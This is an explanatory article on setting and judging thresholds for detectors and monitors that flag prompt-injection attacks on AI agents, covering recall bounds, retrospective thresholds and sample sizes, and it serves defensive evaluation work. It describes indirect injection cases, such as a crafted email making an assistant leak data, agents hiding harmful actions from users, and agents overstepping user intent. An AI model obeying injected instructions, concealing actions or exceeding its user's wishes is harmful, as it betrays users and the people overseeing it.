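# Setting and judging detector thresholds that must catch every successful attack

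## Detectors, thresholds and the demand to catch every successful attack

A detector is a program that gives each item it examines a score, with higher scores for more suspicious items, and flags the item if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. Spam filters and card-fraud alarms work this way, as do many of the monitors that companies now put around AI systems. A detector can miss an attack or flag something harmless, and once it has been built, the threshold is the main control over which error happens more often. Security teams want a threshold that catches every attack that does damage. The easiest way to choose one, though it has problems, is to look at the attacks that have already done damage and set the threshold just below the lowest score among them.

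One example is an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading emails, opening web pages, editing files and paying bills. Strangers wrote much of what it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking on anything.

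Kale and Vishwanath trained linear probes to catch such text. These are small classifiers that read the agent's internal activations just after a tool has returned something. The probe's score estimates how likely the tool output is to contain an injection. A flagged output goes to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the conversation. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a probe also scans tool outputs, but a flag only adds a warning to what the agent reads, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that block the query entirely, so every false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

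### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor has scored ten runs of an agent (the numbers are invented). Five runs contained a successful attack and scored 0.95, 0.88, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.31. The other five were clean, meaning they contained no attack, and scored 0.58, 0.42, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.06.

| Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
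| 0.60 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.31 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The middle column gives the recall, the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. Medical writers call this sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it the true-positive rate. The right-hand column gives the clean false-positive rate, the share of attack-free runs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 catches no more attacks and adds two false alarms. Catching the last attack, an outlier at 0.31, requires lowering the threshold to 0.31, where the monitor also flags most of the clean runs.

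The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the clean false-positive rate, with one point for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve, often written AUROC, is the share of attack–clean pairs in which the attack has the higher score, with ties counting half. The ten runs form 25 attack–clean pairs. Each of the four high-scoring attacks scores higher than all five clean runs, and the attack at 0.31 scores higher than two, so the area is 22/25, or 0.88. Because the area averages over all thresholds, it does not give the recall or the false alarms at the one threshold a team will use.

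Real monitors face the same trade-off, and at their scale it costs money. Kale and Vishwanath projected how their probes would perform on a million tool outputs, 1% of which carried an attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, a conventionally trained probe flagged a median of 100% of the successful attacks across six models, in applications it had seen in training. It also sent 315,000 outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. A stricter threshold cut the checks to 20,000 and the recall to 79%. Their own probe, which also trained on harmless text that looks like an injection, offered a better trade-off, but the stricter threshold still lowered its recall, from 99% with 74,000 checks to 95% with 21,000.

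Anthropic reports a similar exchange for the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower stage added to reconsider whatever the first had flagged, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. (The change came from the added stage, not from a moved threshold, and the dangerous actions were 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user wanted, which is a different problem from injection.)

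### Attempted and successful attacks

Most attacks on agents fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to inject instructions into 13 models. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

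*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when attacks fail. It reports 14,560 automated attacks on an open-source agent framework, of which a rule-based judge counted 819, or 5.6%, as full successes. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of the runs. In another 21.6%, the injected text reached the model, but the agent did nothing that met the criteria for even partial compliance.

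An agent's owner can reasonably care mainly about successful attacks, a much smaller set than attempted ones, because an attack that the model refused has leaked nothing. The model's own refusals are the first defence, and a monitor is useful for catching the attacks that get past them. The owner can also reasonably want none of those missed, since one success may be enough to leak a password or send an irreversible payment, and attackers can try again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives benchmark figures for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% attack success on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen.

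A failed attack is still evidence that somebody is attacking, and the same text may work on the next try or against the next model. A detector that reads only the incoming text also can't easily tell which attacks will work. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examines a sample of errors from a system that had to predict whether an attack would fully succeed. Half of those errors were near misses, in which all the signs of an attack were present but the chain of steps was not completed.

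Many published recall figures count all attempted attacks, including those that fail. Jacob and colleagues report that their detector catches 65.3% of injections at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, counting every injection in the test set, whether or not it would have worked. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) likewise computes recall over all attacked web pages and measures attack success separately. Recall on attempts can be a poor guide to recall on successful attacks. If 20 of 400 attempts succeed and a detector flags 390 attempts, its recall on attempts is 97.5%, but if the ten it misses all succeed, its recall on successful attacks is 50%.

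The evidence conflicts on whether the attacks a detector misses are less likely to succeed than those it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds nearly the same success rate for attacks that two production detectors missed (39 to 44%) and attacks they caught (37 to 46%). Those detectors missed more than half of the successful attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tested their probe on applications it was not trained on. For four of six models, the agent had obeyed a far smaller share of the missed attacks than of the caught ones (8% against 49% for Qwen3.5-9B). For the other two models, there was little or no difference. Recall on successful attacks therefore has to be measured on those attacks, not inferred from recall on all attacks.

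Successful attacks are getting scarce. At the 0.2% success rate for Claude Opus 5, 400 single attempts would yield fewer than one success on average, and collecting twenty would take about 10,000. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) faced the same shortage because the older frontier agents in its recorded runs mostly refused. It had another model, Gemma 4, continue those runs, in two thirds of the cases as though the agent had given in. This produced 1,881 staged examples of obedience, which a detector may score differently from real ones.

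### Two orders of work

A team with some attacks and their scores can pick a threshold before it looks at the test outcomes or after.

*SearchInject* (2026), which screens search results for pages that carry injections, takes the first approach. It chooses its threshold on a separate calibration set that is not used for training or testing. Among the thresholds that quarantine at most 0.5% of clean results, it takes the one with the highest recall. This threshold was 0.973853, which gave a recall of 80.4% on the calibration data, and it stayed fixed during the test. A threshold pre-set in this way can perform worse than hoped in the test, with lower recall or more false alarms, and *SearchInject* states that it does not guarantee the 0.5% limit will hold on new samples.

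The other course is to run the attacks, see which succeeded, and set the threshold at the lowest score among the successes. For the ten invented runs, that is 0.31. This is a retrospective threshold, which some papers call an "oracle threshold" because choosing it takes knowledge that no one has when an attack arrives. Recall on those attacks is then 100% by construction, and would be even if the detector assigned scores at random. For any detector, this figure tends to overstate recall on new attacks.

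Retrospective thresholds still have legitimate uses. One is to compare two detectors fairly, by setting both to the same recall and seeing which raises fewer false alarms. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) does this at 90% recall for detectors of tampered training labels, but warns that a defender cannot set that threshold, because finding it requires knowing which labels are bad. A fixed rule that a defender could apply caught 91.3% in one of its image tasks and only 67.7% in another. Another use is to show that no workable threshold exists for a detector on a given dataset. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) used the labels of its hardest harmless inputs to search for a threshold, and for one fine-tuned detector found none that kept false alarms on those inputs to 5% at a usable recall. A search without the labels would therefore fail on the same data too. Kale and Vishwanath also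 report the recall at a threshold that flags 5% of matched clean cases, and they class it as a measure, not a deployable setting.

### A running example

The arithmetic of thresholds is easier to follow when the true distribution of scores is known. It never is in practice, so this example is invented. A red team, people who attack a system to test it, makes 400 attempts on an agent, and 20 succeed. The agent also completes 2,000 clean runs. The scores for clean runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores for attacks, successful or not, follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation.

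The difference between a random attack score and a random clean score then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the attack score is higher with probability Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, and by the usual standards it indicates a very good detector. With the threshold at 3, long-run recall is 50% and the detector flags about 0.13% of clean runs, or about 3 in 2,000. With the threshold at 2, recall is 84%, about 17 of the 20 successes, and the detector flags 2.3% of clean runs, about 45 of the 2,000.

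A success rate of 5% is close to the 5.6% that Ying and colleagues measured, but the smooth curves are unrealistic. In the tests of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for harmful prompts, the average score was 0.79 for attacks with a machine-optimised string of characters, 0.63 for attacks in Base64 encoding, and 0.05 for DrAttack prompts, which break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A threshold of 0.03 caught all the DrAttack prompts, 0.04 caught three quarters of them, and 0.07 caught none. No single bell curve describes such a mixture, and twenty successes drawn from it might include many DrAttack prompts or none.

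Suppose the red team reports a threshold that catches all 20 of its successful attacks. That is perfect recall on one sample, but the threshold may miss future attacks. Anyone planning to rely on it should first ask what recall the result supports.

The agent's owner also needs to know how many false positives come with that recall on the traffic the agent handles, in a unit that means something to them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs and translating them into blocked tasks. The rate per episode can be much higher than the rate per call. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a nominal rate of 5% per call meant that 59% of episodes had at least one flag.

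Either figure may change in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) checks the false-positive rate by fixing a threshold on one set of harmless inputs and measuring the rate on another. Kale and Vishwanath found that, for one of their six models, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training data flagged 11% on new tasks in the same applications.

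## Counting successful attacks and stating what a recall figure supports

In the running example, recall is calculated over 20 successful attacks, so adding or removing one run from that count can shift recall by about five percentage points. Careful people often disagree about whether a single run counts as a successful attack.

### Deciding which attacks succeeded

In the DeepSeek Harness study, Ying and colleagues had two judges assess each of the 14,560 automated attack runs described earlier. The first judge is a fixed set of rules. If the attacker wanted an action, such as an email to a particular address, the rules count a full success when the agent calls the right tool with the expected details, and a partial success when it calls the tool but gets a critical detail wrong. For three of the 35 attack objectives, the attacker only wanted the agent to print a certain string. A short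 reply made up mostly of that string counts as a full success, and a reply that merely quotes it counts as a partial success at most. The second judge is a language model that reads the whole record of the run alongside the attacker's objective and rates the run a full success, a partial success or a failure.

The rules found 819 full successes and 298 partial ones, while the language model found 772 full and 1,060 partial. The denominator for recall is similar under either judge if a team counts only full successes. If the team also counts partial ones, the denominator is 1,117 under the rules and 1,832 under the model.

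The two totals are similar but cover different runs. Among attacks that disguised their wording, the rules counted 13.6% as full successes and the language model about 9%. This difference of roughly 50 runs is slightly more than the gap between 819 and 772, so the language model must have counted a few more successes than the rules did among the remaining attacks. Ying and colleagues explain that a tool call or a target word can appear in a run even when the agent hasn't done what the attacker wanted.

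Neither judge is right for every owner. An agent that sends money to the wrong account has only partly complied with the attacker, but a bank would still want to count that run because the money is gone. Full successes also vary in seriousness. The language model judged 35.7% of the runs where the agent only had to print a string to be full successes, compared with 2.5% of the runs that required an action. The three printing objectives therefore accounted for about 58% of its successes. A detector's recall on that set would mostly measure how well it catches attacks that only made the agent print a string.

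*Confidently Wrong* tested 210 injections hidden in documents. A program detected compliance that leaves an obvious trace, such as an emoji, a block of Base64 or a reply in a foreign language, and a language model judged the rest. Because models sometimes use emoji unprompted, the study also ran the same documents without injections and subtracted that background rate. This corrects the overall success rate but can't show which individual runs were spontaneous. That is a problem when setting a threshold by the lowest-scoring success, which requires individual runs to be labelled correctly.

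The numerator needs a definition too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own defence for a standard through which language models find and call tools. The defence can allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person. Without its optional language-model reviewer, its recall on 3,479 malicious texts was 94.8% if a referral counts as a catch and 0.8% if only a denial does. It referred 68.5% of all traffic, so the higher figure assumes that somebody reads more than two thirds of everything. (No agent acted on these texts, so the figures concern malicious texts, not successful attacks.)

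### Whether failed attempts can stand in for successes

The red team has 20 successes and 380 failures. If the failures could count as well, the sample would be twenty times larger.

They can count if success is unrelated to the detector's score. At a given threshold, this means that the attacks the detector flags succeed as often as the ones it misses. The general relation follows from the definition of conditional probability:

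recall on successes = recall on attempts × (success rate among flagged attempts ÷ success rate among all attempts)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of attack attempts, and 4% of the flagged attempts succeed, compared with 12% of the missed ones. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%, so recall on successes is 0.9 × 4% / 4.8% = 75%, lower than the 90% recall on attempts. If missed attempts succeed less often than flagged ones, recall on successes is higher than recall on attempts.

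The best evidence for using failed attacks as a proxy for successful ones comes from *Confidently Wrong*, where missed and caught attacks succeeded at similar rates, but the 95% intervals around those rates are wide. For a ProtectAI detector, tested against the larger of two small open models, the intervals are 31 to 46% for missed attacks and 34 to 58% for caught ones. For the larger of two Meta detectors, they are 36 to 54% for missed attacks and 27 to 46% for caught ones. Recall on successful attacks was still close to recall on all attempts, at 36% versus 32% for the ProtectAI detector and 40% versus 44% for the Meta detector.

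Because the intervals overlap, the study found no evidence of a difference, but this does not show that the rates are equal. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that attacks caught by ProtectAI's detector could succeed anywhere from 6 percentage points less often to 22 points more often. The comparison for Meta's smaller detector includes only 11 caught attacks, two or three of which succeeded.

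There is also reason to expect the result to change with the mix of attacks. Injections with instructions to answer in emoji succeeded every time, while those with instructions to use Base64 or translate succeeded between a third and half of the time. Meta's larger detector missed 22% of the injections that carried scams or misinformation but 69% of those that changed the form of the output. When the success rate and the score both depend on the kind of attack, they can easily be related to each other. Kale and Vishwanath found such a relation for four of their six models, as described earlier.

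A team can compare the scores of successful and failed attacks in its own data, but with 20 successes, only a large difference would show up. Failed attempts help with building a detector and finding its weak points, but a claim about successful attacks should rest on the 20 successes.

### Attacks that share a template

Even 20 may be too generous. The standard formulas assume that attacks are independent, but when a wording succeeds, red teams usually try it again with another target or in another file format. A detector will tend to catch all of these versions or miss them all, depending on whether it recognises the wording.

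Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. If n attacks fall into families of m, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes, caught or missed, of two attacks from the same family. It is 0 if being in the same family makes no difference and 1 if the detector always catches or misses a whole family together. Suppose the red team's 20 successes came from five templates with four variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is then 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8.

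Adding evidence requires new templates, because more variants of the same five would hardly help. Ten variants of each would make 50 attacks with an effective number of about 9, and the effective number cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 10 here.

When families are large, even a weak correlation within them greatly reduces the effective sample size. The three printing objectives in the DeepSeek Harness study account for about 446 of the language model's full successes, or roughly 149 each. If ρ were only 0.1, those 446 would provide about as much information as 28 independent attacks.

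The correlation depends on the detector as well as on the attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their corpus of 5,000 malicious and harmless texts consisted largely of copies and of texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and that it came from at most 1,286 independent groups. They calculated each 95% interval first by treating all texts as independent and then by resampling whole groups. For a simple rule-based detector, resampling groups widened the recall interval from 59.4–62.7% to 58.1–64.0%, a factor of about 1.8. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 3,479 malicious texts measured that detector's recall about as precisely as 1,050 independent texts would have. For the full defence, the equivalent number was roughly 1,900.

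The wrappers also made the attacks easier to catch. The full defence flagged 86% of malicious texts on their own and 98% of the same texts in a wrapper, because the wrappers for malicious texts also contained attack phrases. On distinct unwrapped texts, its recall was 85.8%, nine points below the headline 94.8%. An effective sample size can widen an interval to allow for repetition, but it can't correct the bias the wrappers introduced.

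When a detector catches every attack, the results contain no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same. The team has to assume a value or estimate one from the misses at a stricter threshold. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting templates instead of attacks.

### What a perfect result shows

Suppose the team fixed the threshold before the test, and the detector then caught all n successful attacks. If the attacks are independent and typical of future ones, and the detector's true recall is r, the probability of catching all n is rⁿ.

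A detector with 50% recall would almost never catch 20 out of 20, so the result makes such a low recall hard to believe. The 95% lower bound is the value of r at which a perfect result would happen only one time in twenty. Setting rⁿ = 0.05 gives

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all 20 attacks in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. The report on the test should read "20 of 20 caught, lower bound 86%". When every attack is caught, the bound is 5% for one attack, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 90.5% for thirty.

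The running example shows why the allowance is needed. If the team had fixed its threshold at 1.5, where long-run recall is 93.3%, that threshold would catch all 20 attacks in about a quarter of 20-attack tests, because 0.933²⁰ is about 0.25. In each of those tests, a report of "100% recall" would overstate long-run recall by almost seven points, while the bound of 86% would be correct.

If many teams calculate lower bounds in this way, at most 5% of them will get a bound above their detector's true recall. This doesn't mean that a detector with a lower bound of 86% has a 95% probability of a true recall above 86%. Such a probability requires an assumption about which recall values were plausible before the test. If every value from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, catching 20 out of 20 attacks gives a 95% probability that the true recall is above 0.05^(1/21), or 86.7%, so the choice of method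 makes little difference in this case.

The templates matter more. With an effective number of 8, the bound for the red team's 20 attacks falls from 86% to 69%, though this figure rests on one approximation on top of another. A fuller model, which draws each template's recall from a beta distribution with the same correlation of 0.5, gives 74%. Counting only the five templates gives 55%. The team could reasonably report any of these bounds if it also reports the assumption behind it.

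The formula applies only because the detector could have failed the test, so it doesn't hold for a retrospective threshold. It also doesn't cover kinds of attack that are missing from the sample.

For larger samples, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983. With 30 attacks and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. With 300 attacks and no misses, it could be as high as 1%. The rule is too pessimistic for very small samples. With five attacks, it gives a lower bound on recall of 40%, while the exact bound is 55%.

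### Why the textbook interval fails at 100 percent

Many people would instead use the interval taught in introductory statistics, which puts a margin around the observed proportion p. For a one-sided 95% bound the margin is

1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is 1, the term (1 − p) is zero, and so is the margin. The interval for 20 of 20 runs from 100% to 100%, as does the interval for 2 of 2. The formula uses the variation in the sample to estimate how much results vary, and a sample with no misses has no variation. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, fails in the same way, since any resample of 20 catches is another 20 catches.

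The exact binomial interval avoids the problem and also handles misses. For k catches out of n, the lower bound is the recall at which k or more catches would happen only 5% of the time. If the red team's detector caught 18 of 20, that means adding up the probabilities of 18, 19 and 20 catches:

190 r¹⁸(1 − r)² + 20 r¹⁹(1 − r) + r²⁰ = 0.05

Solving this numerically gives r = 0.717, so the bound is 71.7%, whereas the textbook formula would give 79%. For 19 of 20, the exact bound is 78.4%. With a perfect score, only the last term remains, and the equation becomes r²⁰ = 0.05 again.

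Published intervals are usually two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. For 20 of 20, this difference in convention alone lowers the exact lower bound from 86.1% (one-sided) to 83.2% (two-sided).

The choice of judge can also change the exact bound considerably. If a second judge reads the 400 attempts and decides that two more succeeded, both with scores below the threshold, recall falls from 20 of 20 (100%) to 20 of 22 (91%), and the lower bound falls from 86% to 74%.

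### How many attacks a claim needs

Solving the formula for the number of successful attacks gives how many a detector must catch, without a miss, to support a given recall. The table lists this number, the number needed if the team allows one miss, and the average number of attempts needed to collect the no-miss number at two success rates. These rates are 5%, from the running example, and 0.2% per attempt, which Schneier on Security quoted for Claude Opus 5.

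| Recall to be shown | Successes, no miss | Successes, one miss | Attempts at 5% success | Attempts at 0.2% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 580 | 14,500 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 | 29,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 | 149,500 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 59,900 | 1,497,500 |

Each additional nine in the recall figure requires about ten times as many attacks. The table cannot have a row for 100%, because 0.05^(1/n) is below 1 for every finite n, so a small enough miss rate is always consistent with the results, however many attacks the detector has caught.

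The figures assume that attacks are independent, which is the hardest condition to meet in automated red-teaming. The 819 successes found by the rules in the DeepSeek Harness study came from at most 35 objectives. For a detector that caught all 819, the lower bound on recall would be 99.6% if the successes were independent, but 91.8% if the detector catches or misses each objective as a whole.

Medical testing has faced the same sample-size problem for longer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British medicines regulator accepted tests for emergency use on data from as few as 30 infected people and described a sensitivity of 97% as desirable. In *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, Sammut-Powell, Reynard and colleagues (2022) calculated that with 30 people, a test can reach 97% only by missing nobody, and even then there is a 10.5% chance that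 its true sensitivity is below 93%. With 150 people and four misses, that chance is 1.7%. They found that a trial needs 60 people and no misses to be 95% sure of a sensitivity of at least 95%. They assumed at the start that all sensitivities were equally plausible and tried sample sizes in steps of ten, so their 60 agrees well with the 59 in the table.

Even a good detector can fail such a test. A detector with a true recall of 99% catches all 59 out of 59 attacks only 55% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁹ is about 0.55. Nearly half of the teams with such a detector would therefore fail to show that it exceeds the 95% target. A detector with a true recall of 99.9% passes 94% of the time.

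Larger tests that allow a few misses are fairer to good detectors. Catching at least 92 of 93 attacks supports the same claim of 95% recall, and a detector with 99% recall does this 76% of the time. If the test has 124 attacks and allows two misses, the same detector passes 87% of the time.

The team has to choose the size of the test and the number of allowed misses beforehand. Suppose it plans for 59 attacks, sees one miss, and then collects 34 more, hoping to catch 92 out of 93. A detector with 95% recall would pass either test alone no more than 5% of the time. If the team allows the larger test after a miss in the smaller one, the detector would pass about 7.5% of the time, and every further extension raises that chance.

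Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, recommend this kind of planning for medical tests. Researchers should first decide the lowest sensitivity that would justify using the test, given the harm of a missed case, and then require the lower confidence limit, not just the observed figure, to exceed it. One example concerns rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children, with a minimum sensitivity of 85%. If the true sensitivity is 92%, the study needs 179 infected children to have a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds the minimum. The actual study made no such calculation. One rule exceeded 85% on both sensitivity and specificity, but its lower confidence limits did not, and the researchers did not accept the rule.

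Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, of which no more than 11% justified their sample size. They also point out that a target for sensitivity alone is usually pointless, because anyone can reach it by moving the threshold. A sensitivity target therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false positives.

### Perfect scores from a handful of cases

Breakdowns by attack type often include figures based on small samples. The audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş lists the recall of their full defence for 31 types of attack, counting referrals as catches. Recall is 100% for 18 of the types, but nine of those have five texts each, one has four and eight have only one. Only two types have enough texts for a useful estimate, and none of the others has more than six. Recall for those two was 97.1% on 2,676 indirect injections and 87.0% on 717 direct ones.

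A detector that catches 87% of a type will catch five out of five about half the time, so the nine types with perfect scores on five texts may be detected no better than direct injections. The lower bound on recall is 55% for each of these types, and 5% for a type whose only text was caught. The seven recall figures of 0% are just as uninformative, because each comes from one missed text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş warn that results for types with fewer than 20 texts are only descriptive.

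In *SweepSketch*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2026) test a network defence on more cases. The defence detects attacks that spread traffic thinly over a whole block of internet addresses, so that no single machine receives an alarming amount. After they calibrated it on harmless traffic, it caught all 55 attacked blocks. If the blocks are independent, the lower bound on recall is 94.7%. An older method caught 54 of 55, for a bound of 91.7%, and Yan and colleagues report that the difference is not significant. They also report a recall of 1.0 for each of ten types of attack, but three of those types come from a single recording each.

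A median sensitivity of 100% can also mislead. Jewell, Hobson and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Evaluation of a Method for Automated Detection of Spreading Depolarizations*, tested software that monitors the brains of intensive-care patients for waves of electrical disturbance, which are linked to worse recovery. They fixed the threshold on earlier patients, then ran the software on 91 recordings of about a day each, from 18 patients, in which an expert marked the true events. Sensitivity could be calculated only for the 48 recordings that contained an event. It was 100% in 27 of them, so the median was 100% even though the software missed events in the other 21.

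But 14 of the 27 perfect recordings contained one event each. Jewell and colleagues compared the software's counts with the expert's across all the recordings and put its overall sensitivity at about 79%. The median gave a day with one event the same weight as a day with dozens, and the software did worst on some of the busiest days.

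## Why a threshold chosen after the outcomes are known overstates performance

A red team that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores of its 20 successful attacks can always report perfect recall by setting the threshold at the lowest score. If that causes too many false alarms, the team can move the threshold up to the third-lowest score, miss two attacks and report 90% recall. On new attacks, recall at either threshold is lower on average, and the size of the drop can be calculated with a counting argument.

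### Where a new attack lands

Suppose n attacks succeeded and the team sets the threshold at the k-th lowest attack score. The detector misses the k − 1 attacks below the threshold and flags the rest, so

apparent recall = (n − k + 1) / n

Now another successful attack arrives from the same source. If it is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The detector misses it if it takes one of the k lowest places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Therefore

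expected recall on new attacks = (n − k + 1) / (n + 1)

The scores of 20 attacks divide the scale into 21 gaps, and a new attack's score is equally likely to fall into each of them. A threshold at the lowest score has one gap below it, so recall on new attacks averages 20/21, or 95.2%, although the team reported 100%. A threshold at the third-lowest score has three gaps below it, so recall averages 18/21, or 85.7%, although the team reported 90%.

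The difference between the two formulas is called the optimism. It is the amount by which performance on the data used to choose a threshold exceeds performance on new data from the same source, and it equals the apparent recall divided by n + 1. For a reported recall of 100%, the optimism is 9.1 percentage points with 10 attacks, 4.8 with 20 and 0.3 with 300.

A team can see the effect in its own data by removing one attack at a time and setting the threshold at the lowest score among the other 19. The removed attack scores above that threshold in 19 of the 20 trials. In the remaining trial, the detector misses the removed attack, which has the lowest score of all 20. The original result counted that attack as caught only because the team had used its score to set the threshold.

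These are averages over many red teams, and any one team's threshold may do better or worse. The literature on *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that set thresholds from the sorted scores of a calibration set, gives the full distribution of the true miss rate. The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) replaces each score with the share of the population that scores below it. If the scores are independent and have no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. The k-th smallest of n such shares follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, and it is the true miss rate of a threshold set at the k-th lowest attack score.

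The result is older than conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects it to the statistician Samuel Wilks's classical tolerance limits, which use sorted measurements to find a range that covers a given share of a population.

The variance of this distribution is the average miss rate times the average recall, divided by n + 2. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this formula to show why larger calibration sets help. For the third-lowest of 20 scores, the standard deviation is 7.5 percentage points and the optimism is 4.3. As the number of attacks n grows, the optimism shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 attacks and a reported 90%, the optimism is 0.9 points and the standard deviation is still 3.1.

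### The same lower bound by another route

A threshold chosen after the outcomes are known necessarily catches every attack used to choose it, so the argument behind the lower bounds for pre-set thresholds does not apply. But a different argument, based on the sorted scores, gives the same lower bounds.

At some score, the detector's true recall is 86.1%. A threshold set at the lowest of 20 attack scores is above that score only if all 20 attacks scored above it, which has probability 0.861²⁰, or 5%. In the other 95% of samples, the threshold is at or below that score, so recall is at least 86.1%. The same bound applies to a pre-set threshold that catches 20 of 20 attacks.

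Consider the threshold at which true recall is 71.7%. The third-lowest attack score lies above it only if at least 18 of the 20 attacks do, and the probability of that is again 5%, from the same binomial sum that gave the bound for 18 of 20. In general, a threshold set at the k-th lowest attack score has the same lower bound on true recall as a pre-set threshold that missed k − 1 attacks.

| Successful attacks | Reported 100%: average recall on new attacks | Reported 100%: lower bound | Reported 90%: average recall on new attacks | Reported 90%: lower bound |
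|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 74.1% | 81.8% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 71.7% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 94.2% | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 89.1% | 83.6% |

A threshold set before the test has a fixed true recall, and the recall measured on the test varies from one test to another but equals the true recall on average. When a team instead chooses the threshold after seeing the outcomes, so that it catches a given number of the attacks, the measured recall is fixed and the true recall varies around an average below it.

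A team that uses a retrospective threshold loses little if it states its rule before seeing the scores. For example, a team could announce that it will use the third-lowest of 20 scores as its threshold, then report "18 of 20, lower bound 72%". That bound is as reliable as the one for a pre-set threshold. Reporting that the detector has 90% recall would be a mistake.

The rule for choosing the threshold must be fixed before the outcomes are known. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) fixes k at the start of its derivation, and the Beta distribution holds only under that condition. An average guarantee is also weak for a team that will set its threshold only once. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard conformal guarantee controls only the average, while the lower tail of the Beta distribution shows how often a team draws an unfavourable sample.

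The bound also doesn't measure how good the detector is. If a detector assigned scores at random, a threshold at the lowest of 20 attack scores would still catch 95.2% of new attacks on average, because it would flag 95.2% of all inputs. A good detector reaches the same recall with far fewer false alarms.

All of this assumes that attacks are independent, so the allowance for shared templates applies here too. Ties are less of a problem for recall. If several attacks share the threshold score, the detector flags all of them, so recall can only be higher than the formulas give, though the false-positive rate may also rise. Coarse scores produce many ties. One detector in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* could give only 21 different scores to 50,000 images.

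### False positives at a recall nobody achieved

In the running example, attack scores centre on 3 and clean scores on 0, both with standard deviation 1. A true recall of 90% requires a threshold of 1.72, which flags 4.3% of clean runs. A threshold set at the third-lowest of 20 attack scores catches 18 of them, so measured recall is also 90%, but that score is typically about 1.88, which flags 3.0% of clean runs. On the red team's 2,000 clean runs, that is about 60 false alarms instead of 86.

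The clean runs played no part in choosing the threshold, so 3.0% is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate at 1.88. But a threshold of 1.88 catches only about 87% of attacks. A report of "90% recall at 3.0% false positives" therefore combines a fair false-positive rate with an optimistic recall, and the detector doesn't achieve both at any threshold.

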